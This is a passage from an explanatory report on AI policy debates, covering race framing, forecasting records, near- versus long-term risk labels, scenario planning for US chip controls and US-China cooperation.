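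Critics also worry that politicians will use talk of a race to excuse bad policy. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, observed that public discussion of AI was drifting towards competition and "arms races", and warned that such framing becomes hard to change. In the late 1950s, for example, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour and demanded more missiles. By late 1961 American intelligence put the number of Soviet long-range missile launchers at 10 to 25, fewer than the United States had. The episode shows why a gap should be measured before money is spent to close it. It doesn't show that every claimed race is imaginary, since the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite.

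### Nordmann's "if and then"

In *If and Then*, the philosopher of technology Nordmann (2007) criticised speculative planning during the excitement about nanotechnology. He describes arguments that begin with a technology that might be possible, drop the "if", and end with a consequence that requires action now. For example, if doctors could stop people ageing, withholding the treatment might amount to letting them die. Without the "if", the argument implies that anyone who doubts today's anti-ageing research is already complicit in murder.

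Extending a trend can lead people to treat a hypothetical capability as an expected one. In 2002 paralysed patients could send a computer two bits of information a minute through electrodes, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. Participants in a workshop calculated that at this rate patients might communicate as fast as natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that spelling out letters by concentrating was not the start of a trend towards transmitting thoughts.

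People can also confuse what the laws of physics allow with what engineers can build. This distinction was central to the dispute over molecular assemblers. Or they can reverse the burden of proof. Nick Bostrom wrote in 2006 that anyone who described the world of 2050 without human-level AI was making "a big assumption", so people should consider the possibility that it would exist. Nordmann replied that failing to rule something out is not a reason to believe in it. He contrasted this with global warming, where people first convinced themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it.

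Nordmann calls ethical concern a scarce resource. Concern about machines that read minds leaves less for deep-brain stimulation, in which doctors already use implanted electrodes to alter patients' movements and moods.

Nordmann's critics reply that priorities should depend on how much good attention to an issue can do, not on whether the issue is speculative. Nobody can foresee where research will lead, so ethicists who refused to consider uncertain outcomes could offer scientists no guidance while the research could still change direction. If an unlikely disaster would be bad enough, it may deserve preparation even when a certain but trivial problem deserves none.

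Nordmann is right that a conditional gives no reason to act without some reason to believe its condition will be met. But someone has to judge which futures are credible, and his own judgements have a mixed record. In 2023 two American teams decoded paralysed patients' attempted speech at 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of conversation. The workshop's date was too early, but its participants were right to expect enormous improvement. Many forecasters also now expect human-level AI well before 2050. His scepticism about molecular manufacturing has held up much better.

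### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a widely discussed case for ordinary institutions. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that its economic effects will take decades. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

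Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and adopting them. Like Ding, they expect adoption to lag behind invention, partly because mistakes can have serious consequences. They cite a study that found 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject calculations that multiply the probability of an AI catastrophe by the harm it would cause. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Neither method works for an AI catastrophe, so estimates of its probability are personal judgements that often differ by a factor of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the main assumptions behind those policies were wrong.

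They mainly recommend *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They oppose *nonproliferation*, limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Someone who uses AI to design a biological weapon still needs materials and equipment, so a government can screen orders for them whether or not AI played a part. But one leaked model can defeat a defence that relies mainly on nonproliferation.

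Narayanan and Kapoor developed the argument in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They consider government action extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm is evident, burdens someone other than the wrongdoer, and bypasses the normal policymaking process. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. A month later, the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's models had all three. Narayanan and Kapoor regard chip controls as a modest intervention, but doubt that they can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by more than a few months.

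The May essay was a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees that AI has affected jobs slowly but not that its risks are normal. He points out that models acquire dangerous abilities their developers didn't expect, which he thinks could justify stopping companies from selling some products. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a technology whose effects arrive gradually at first may still be unlike any earlier one. The post still accepts that the recommended policies may be right, because it's even more important to keep improving defences if a technology is abnormal.

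Slow adoption also gives little protection against misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for a large organisation to change its habits. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. In hacking, the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Mythos helped defenders find flaws, but GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes into attacks. The defenders' success depended partly on Anthropic withholding Mythos from everyone else. Restricting access can thus allow time to build resilience, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept this reasoning in the case of government testing before release.

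Resilience is politically difficult because it needs money from Congress and years of cooperation among agencies, hospitals, schools and power companies, while a president acting alone can put pressure on a few AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government is bad at the ordinary policymaking they recommend. A sceptic could reply that a second-best restriction is better than a resilience programme that never gets funded. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that governments that neglect resilience will eventually have to take harsher, less effective measures.

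The label may also suggest more than they intend. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that their argument against drastic intervention doesn't apply to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

### How good have the forecasts been?

Early AI researchers predicted far too much. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost 40. Recent public predictions have often failed too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent predictions, and only one of the five it had settled by August 2026 had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site selects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

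Surveys have been less biased. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the dates that AI researchers predicted for various milestones in a 2016 survey and found six too early and six too late.

Since early 2025, most errors in forecasting AI progress have been underestimates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested to Fortune that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to join the companies building it. This is a good reason to distrust company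 forecasts, but people who dismissed them for that reason would have been misled over this period.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which the median forecasts were mostly close to the actual results, with one large miss on a test of hacking skills. The table includes results from that survey and from Todd's article.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
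|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958: computer becomes world chess champion | By 1968 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Todd, 2025: score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters: combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
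| Epoch AI survey: FrontierMath | 40% by the end of 2025 | 41% |
| Epoch AI survey: Cybench, a hacking test | 62% by the end of 2025 | 82% |

Even in this period, some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI reaching superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. At 65%, AI would advance from fully automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029.

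The recent record badly weakens the argument that governments can wait because AI always arrives later than its promoters say. If a government had needed ten years to prepare for AI that could solve famous mathematical problems, and had trusted the researchers' median date of 2054, it would have started preparing in 2044, 18 years after such AI arrived. Forecasts that put a capability too late make early preparation look less worthwhile than it is.

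The record does not show that forecasts will keep being too slow, because many of the errors since 2025 have the same cause. According to Todd, AI progress sped up in 2024, and forecasters couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last. He often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Twenty errors with one cause are much weaker evidence of a general bias than 20 independent errors. A forecast that is 28 years too late also supports the critics' claim that forecasts are unreliable, even though it undermines the conclusion that governments can wait.

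Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI's economic effects will be slow has held up so far. Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. But by the end of 2025 people were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected. The rapid progress in mathematics is also weak evidence about medicine or public services, where people have to run trials and change institutions.

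Governments also need conditional forecasts, such as how a chip ban would change the gap between two countries. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. They are hard to score because we can't observe what happens both with and without the policy. Better forecasts of AI capabilities therefore don't automatically lead to better forecasts of a policy's effects.

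### Does talk of future risks crowd out present ones?

The critics' claim about limited attention is partly testable. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) examines whether people who read about AI destroying humanity become less worried about harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. The two political scientists ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly in the United States and some in Britain.

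Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about catastrophic risks from AI. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the later experiments, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

Headlines about catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people in every group considered more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, readers of the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a hint of distraction that was on the edge of statistical significance. In the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants, such readers rated it 0.11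 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the distraction argument premise by premise and finds it largely unsupported. It gives the example of California governor Gavin Newsom, who dealt with present uses of AI while also considering proposals about future risks. In 2024 he signed several laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill aimed at preventing catastrophic harm.

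Present and future concerns both rank near the top of experts' worries about AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three areas of AI risk, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. If they had spread their choices evenly, 12.5% would have chosen each area. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied for fourth place at 21.6%.

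This evidence counts against the popular version of the argument, in which frightening headlines make people forget about today's problems. It is much less relevant to budgets, because an agency can't assign the same engineer to two jobs for the same hours, even though a person can worry more about two things at once. Nordmann wrote about how ethicists spend their time and Brookings about researchers' resources, and a survey of public opinion tests neither. A better test would follow an agency's staff before and after it took on work about future capabilities, and check whether its other work slowed down.

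### Several disagreements behind two labels

People often describe the dispute as one between "near-term" and "long-term" concerns. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) described "two seemingly separate communities" and called for bridges between them. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that the labels cause some of the trouble because they combine four separate questions: whether the AI in question exists yet (capabilities), when its effects arrive (impacts), how well people understand the problem (certainty) and how much harm it could do (extremity). The table applies these questions to three problems.

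| Problem | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Exist now | Immediate, but lost careers last decades | Well documented | Serious for many individuals |
| Stolen encrypted data | Quantum computer not yet built | Spies copy data now and read it later | Method known, date unknown | Could affect whole governments |
| AI that escapes human control | Far more advanced AI | Mostly in the future | Disputed | Could affect everyone |

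Only the first and last problems fit the usual labels, and even biased hiring can have very long-term effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers overlook the lasting effects of existing AI because neither camp sees them as part of its work.

The labels also lead people to misunderstand what they disagree about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings with a survey in which most experts did not expect superintelligence soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on it coming soon. The two sides actually disagreed about whether work done now would help.

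*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI can aggravate other threats to humanity's survival through its effects on politics and society. For instance, a government would find it harder to contain a pandemic if AI-generated falsehoods had destroyed public trust. By this argument, a regulator who reduces disinformation today is also working on long-term risk.

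Even after people have defined their terms, they may still disagree about how much they owe to future generations or how much evidence they need before acting. Stix and Maas suggest that they cooperate anyway through an *incompletely theorized agreement*, a term from constitutional law for an agreement on what to do among people who don't agree on why. Such an agreement suits cases where a practical problem is urgent and nobody can settle the underlying dispute soon. Countries with very different philosophies agreed on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in this way.

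Stix and Maas support the idea with examples from other technologies. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public and may have lost influence over policy as a result. From the 1950s, by contrast, some natural and social scientists campaigned together against missile defences and helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited them. These examples are suggestive, but governments also had their own reasons to want the treaty, including the cost of the defences.

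The basis for such an agreement already exists in AI policy. Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare because transformative AI might arrive within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades. But both pairs recommend more technical expertise in government, protection for whistleblowers and a requirement that developers report important information.

They disagree more about open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour releasing them, because competition and wide access help defenders, but acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Anyone who expects such an AI soon therefore has a strong reason to restrict the most capable models. The two sides can't settle this question by agreeing on a policy and setting their reasons aside, because the right choice depends on which forecast is correct, and nobody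 can recall the weights once they are released.

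## Choosing steps that hold up across different futures

Governments have to decide whether to allow chip sales to China while forecasters still disagree about where AI is heading. They can at least check how each decision would turn out under different forecasts. Jake Sullivan, who was US National Security Advisor when the chip controls began, and Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems for the government, proposed a way to do this in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026.

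### Eight possible worlds

Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, ask three questions:

- Will AI progress accelerate towards superintelligence, or will AI stay "bounded and jagged", meaning excellent at some tasks, poor at others and limited for at least a while?
- Will rivals find it easy or hard to catch up after a breakthrough?
- Is China racing to build the most advanced AI, or is it concentrating on using AI and copying American advances?

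Two possible answers to each question give eight combinations. The table summarises what the United States would mainly have to do in each.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Main American task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Get there first and protect the lead |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Manage a lead that worries other countries |
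| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Keep up while strengthening defences |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to prepare for others |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Sustain a long race and adopt AI widely |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead for safety and shared gains |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems before Chinese ones |
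| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make allied systems the default abroad |

China is racing in worlds 1, 3 and 7, but the best American policy differs in each. In world 1, the United States might consider a second Manhattan Project, with public money, industrial coordination and secrecy. It would also tighten export controls at every stage of chip production and guard model weights against theft. Sullivan and Feldman would consider an agreement with China to slow down while safety work catches up, though they expect one to be fragile.

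In world 3, a single national project would give little security, because China would soon have a copy of whatever the project built. The United States would do better to stay at the frontier while improving its defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Chip controls would be nearly useless if China could catch up using good chips of its own, but they could still delay China somewhat if it relied on distillation or theft.

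In world 7, the United States and China would compete to spread their AI systems. Washington would help finance data centres abroad and might give away safe versions of its models, and export controls could in extreme cases hinder these efforts. Strict chip controls therefore go from essential to possibly harmful even though China's ambitions haven't changed.

Sullivan and Feldman want officials to choose the future they think most likely and test each policy against it. They want officials then to hedge against the most dangerous futures by asking which policies would work in several of them, which officials could reverse, and which would do damage if the main guess were wrong. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs such as how quickly rivals reproduce new capabilities, and update the odds of each future.

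Real conditions don't always match a single scenario. The three-month gap between the best public American and Chinese models suggests that catching up is easy, but Chinese companies had far fewer good chips to run their models on, and chips were much harder to copy than models.

It can also be difficult to say which policies are reversible. A president can lift a ban on chip sales to China but can't recall chips already sold, which seems to favour a ban. But a ban also gives Chinese chipmakers new customers and experience that they would keep after it was lifted.

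### The Brookings reply

Sullivan had called the December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales to China "nuts". Brookings' February 2026 commentary *If superintelligence isn't imminent* used his framework to reach the opposite conclusion. It argued that a chip blockade might make sense if superintelligence were close and depended on the best chips, but that AI progress seemed to have "hit a wall". It argued that larger models were bringing only modest gains and that future progress would come from useful applications.

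Progress since then has made that premise outdated. Two months later, Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release because of its hacking abilities. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a guest post by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the think tank IFP, reports that by August AI was regularly making breakthroughs in mathematics. It puts the doubling time of AI capabilities at seven months in software development and five in cybersecurity. A plateau is no longer a reason to loosen the controls, though this progress doesn't prove that superintelligence is close.

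Two of the commentary's other arguments don't depend on a plateau. One is that controls shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and let Chinese chips replace theirs. That loss is real but was small in 2026, when Nvidia had plenty of other buyers and Beijing itself was keeping H200s out.

The other is that controls don't work very well. Brookings pointed to GLM-5, a capable model that the Chinese company Zhipu had built entirely on Chinese chips. Since then, Fist and colleagues report, the White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, then the best Chinese model, on advanced Nvidia chips through cloud services in Thailand. If so, the controls leaked badly, as Brookings would expect. But Moonshot's use of Nvidia chips would also suggest that Chinese chips were still too weak or too scarce. A leak can be a reason to tighten a control or to drop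 it, depending on how hard the leak is to stop.

Chip controls could still have been useful even if AI progress had really plateaued. Sullivan and Feldman think they would remain valuable in world 5, where AI is bounded but catching up is hard and China is racing. Even with rapid AI progress, controls achieve little if China can make enough good chips itself.

### Different aims

Officials who agree about the future may still want different things from it. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, describe six archetypal strategies, each with its own aim:

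- keep the American lead in AI technology, and use it responsibly
- spread AI through the American economy
- make the United States the hub of the world's AI networks
- make AI safe at home
- share the benefits among Americans
- share the benefits with the rest of the world.

Some of these aims conflict. A country that wants to be the hub will sell chips widely, while one that mainly wants to protect its lead may withhold them. A new president with different priorities has less reason to undo a measure that serves several aims.

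Mazarr and Agachi finish with several "no-regret" steps as the foundation for a fuller strategy. People generally use the term for steps that are worth taking whichever future arrives. Fist and colleagues set five conditions for what they call low-regret policy. It should:

- restrict only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm
- avoid slowing the use of existing AI
- be cheap or clearly useful even if AI never automates AI research
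- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that others could easily misuse.

They apply the label generously, since their 23 recommendations include much tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, even though earlier controls helped Chinese toolmakers find customers and China has retaliated with its own controls.

### Expected value and regret

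The table compares four steps in four worlds and leaves out whether China is racing. The payoffs are invented. They show, in arbitrary points, how much better or worse off a country would be than if it did nothing.

| Step | Superintelligence, hard to copy | Superintelligence, easy to copy | Bounded AI, hard to copy | Bounded AI, easy to copy | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
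| Tight chip controls | 50 | 10 | 15 | −10 | 16.3 | 50 |
| Secure model weights | 30 | 15 | 5 | −2 | 12.0 | 70 |
| More electricity and skilled visas | 25 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 20.0 | 75 |
| Crash national project | 100 | −20 | −30 | −40 | 2.5 | 55 |

The average is the expected value if all four worlds are equally likely. *Regret* is how far a step falls short of the best step in the world that arrives. For example, if AI is bounded and easy to copy, the best step is electricity and visas, which scores 15 points. A country that had chosen the crash project would score −40, so its regret would be 55.

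Electricity and visas have the highest expected value, and the crash project has the lowest. Chip controls have the smallest maximum regret, followed by the crash project. Electricity and visas are a no-regret step in the sense policy writers use, because they never lose points. Their maximum regret in the technical sense is the largest of the three, because a country that chose them would miss out on 75 points if superintelligence arrived and was hard to copy.

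The regret ranking ignores probabilities and depends heavily on one guess, the crash project's payoff of 100. If that payoff were 60, the project would drop from second place to last. Ranking by regret makes the riskiest step look better here because that step has the largest possible payoff, although the method is often presented as cautious.

Expected value, by contrast, depends on how likely each world is. Suppose the three worlds without hard-to-copy superintelligence are equally likely. Electricity and visas then have the highest expected value if the chance of hard-to-copy superintelligence is below about 35%, chip controls are best between 35% and 41%, and the crash project is best above that. Two reasonable people could put the chance at 30% and 45%, and no existing evidence could show which of them was right.

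These calculations also assume that a country's choice doesn't affect its rival. If the crash project led China to race harder, and this halved the project's payoff in its best world, chip controls would do as well as the project there and better in the other three. No set of probabilities could then make the project the better choice.

A government can also take several steps at once, and some are worth more together. A crash project is worth much less if a rival can steal the result, so a government that wants one should secure the model weights first.

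### What helps in most worlds

Electricity is useful in almost any future, even one with little demand for AI. Fist and colleagues cite a projection that data centres will use 9–17% of American electricity by 2030, up from 4–5% in 2024. New transmission lines take about ten years on average to plan, permit and build, so a government that waits to see which future arrives will in many cases start too late. Skilled immigrants are also useful in many industries, and they take years to have their full effect.

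A president can tighten chip controls alone but needs Congress for most new visas for skilled workers and for much of what would speed up building power lines. The step with the best average in the invented example is therefore one of those a president has the least authority to take alone.

Securing model weights helps wherever a model is expensive to create and cheap to copy. According to Fist and colleagues, AI companies can't currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing their weights. They cite RAND's estimate that a highly secure data centre for running models would cost $37–50 million as a proof of concept and $277–345 million at full scale. That is a small sum for a government, but the restrictions on researchers could be a greater burden. Securing a model's weights would bring little benefit if free models were almost as good.

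Better defences work no matter which country builds the dangerous AI. Fist and colleagues propose spending $80 million a year to look for new diseases in wastewater, travellers and clinics. They acknowledge that AI had not given novices a significant measured advantage in making biological weapons by mid-2025, but the system would also detect natural outbreaks. Jackson of RAND argued in July 2026 that resilience can help even a country that loses the first sprint for advanced AI.

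### What depends on one belief

A crash national project makes sense mainly for someone who believes that superintelligence is near and that rivals will struggle to copy it. It would also be difficult to organise, because the government would have to take over or direct companies that already have most of the money and expertise. Federal spending on non-defence AI research was about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, while private American investment in AI was more than $109 billion in 2024, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Sullivan and Feldman note that the government would also have to choose between one closely guarded organisation and several competing ones, which might make faster progress.

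The case for tight chip controls depends on the belief that a shortage of computing power will keep rivals behind. Fist and colleagues estimate that American companies have access to about ten times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, and that the American lead was about eight months in August 2026. They think tighter controls could raise the compute advantage to well over 100 times and add several months to the lead. They also cite an industry estimate that stopping distillation could add roughly another seven months, and suggest the total could exceed two years.

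For the lead to reach two years, tighter chip controls and the remaining measures would have to add at least nine months. That is possible, since a further tenfold cut in compute could delay a rival by 17 months. But workarounds could remove most of that delay. The starting estimate may also be too high, at least for hacking, where GLM-5.3 matched Mythos after about five months.

Giving American models away depends on nearly the opposite belief, that AI is bounded and rivals can copy it anyway. If that belief is right, free models could help make American technology the standard abroad, but if it's wrong, the country will have given away its most valuable asset and can't get it back.

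### What may backfire

Some steps can make the feared future more likely. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence while China was not racing, China would start "overnight". An openly announced crash project might prompt China to start racing much earlier.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the competition between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by harming the other even though both would gain from cooperating. In an example with invented numbers, each country gains three points if both cooperate and one if both sabotage each other. A country that sabotages a cooperative rival gains four, and the rival gets nothing. Each country gains one more point by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does, so both choose it and end up with one point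 instead of three.

Root finds that the prospect of "wonder weapons" or a pre-emptive strike makes the competition less stable. Shared dangers, such as AI that neither country can control, could create conditions for cooperation. The model shows how a race can turn into sabotage, but not how likely that is, because the outcome depends on payoffs that nobody has measured.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, regard an all-out race as itself a security risk. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, so that a rival has less to gain from attacking. They propose this as an alternative to both winning the race and slowing it down. This strategy should provoke rivals less than trying to dominate them, though a rival might still see the counter-weapons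 as a threat.

A race can also weaken safety at home. A government that fears losing a three-month lead has a reason to shorten a 30-day test, and if it keeps the project secret, it loses the outside researchers who might notice a fault. A policy can therefore increase a country's lead while making the country's own AI more dangerous to it.

### Critics of advantage as a goal

In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, Lonergan and Jensen argue that a gap with a rival matters only if it is large enough to threaten American security. They think nuclear deterrence and Russia's relative decline leave the United States secure, so it should invest in its own economy and rely less on trade restrictions. They favour a foreign policy of restraint, meaning less intervention abroad, and looser regulation at home. Their argument is strong if AI mainly affects wealth, but weaker if AI could undermine nuclear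 deterrence or let a rival disable power grids.

Ahmed and Chorev (2026), in *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that even a leading country could turn its advantage into dominance, because it would still depend on others for resources. They recommend managing that dependence through cooperation as well as building capacity at home.

Cibralic (2026) raises a moral objection in *The Strategist's Dilemma*. National leaders have special duties to their own citizens, but everyone has a reason to prevent grave harm to anyone. Cibralic argues that leaders should first rule out strategies that carry a risk of irreversible catastrophe, and only then weigh their own country's interests. In the table of invented payoffs, that could mean removing the crash project before calculating any averages. It is hard to decide how much risk is too much, since doing nothing may also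 leave some chance of catastrophe.

Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher made a related argument in *The Age of AI*. Gardels, in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, quotes their view that "an ethic of human preservation" must inform the pursuit of national advantage. They wanted rival leaders to talk regularly and agree on ways to gain time for decisions in a crisis.

Others want countries to be able to slow down together. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that in July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause.

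An agreement to slow down would require each country to check how the other was using its chips without seeing its secrets. Inspectors could rerun a small sample of a data centre's work or infer the type of work from its electricity use. Fist and colleagues report that barely 50 people worldwide work on such methods, and that none is mature. Developing them is a cheap way to keep an agreement possible without committing either country to one.

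Governments have made less progress on restraint than on controls. Presidents Trump and Xi ended their September 2026 summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026). The two countries did agree to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). They were still working out the details in late November, when Brookings held the event *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). Such a channel could stop an accident from turning into a conflict, but it would not limit what either country builds.
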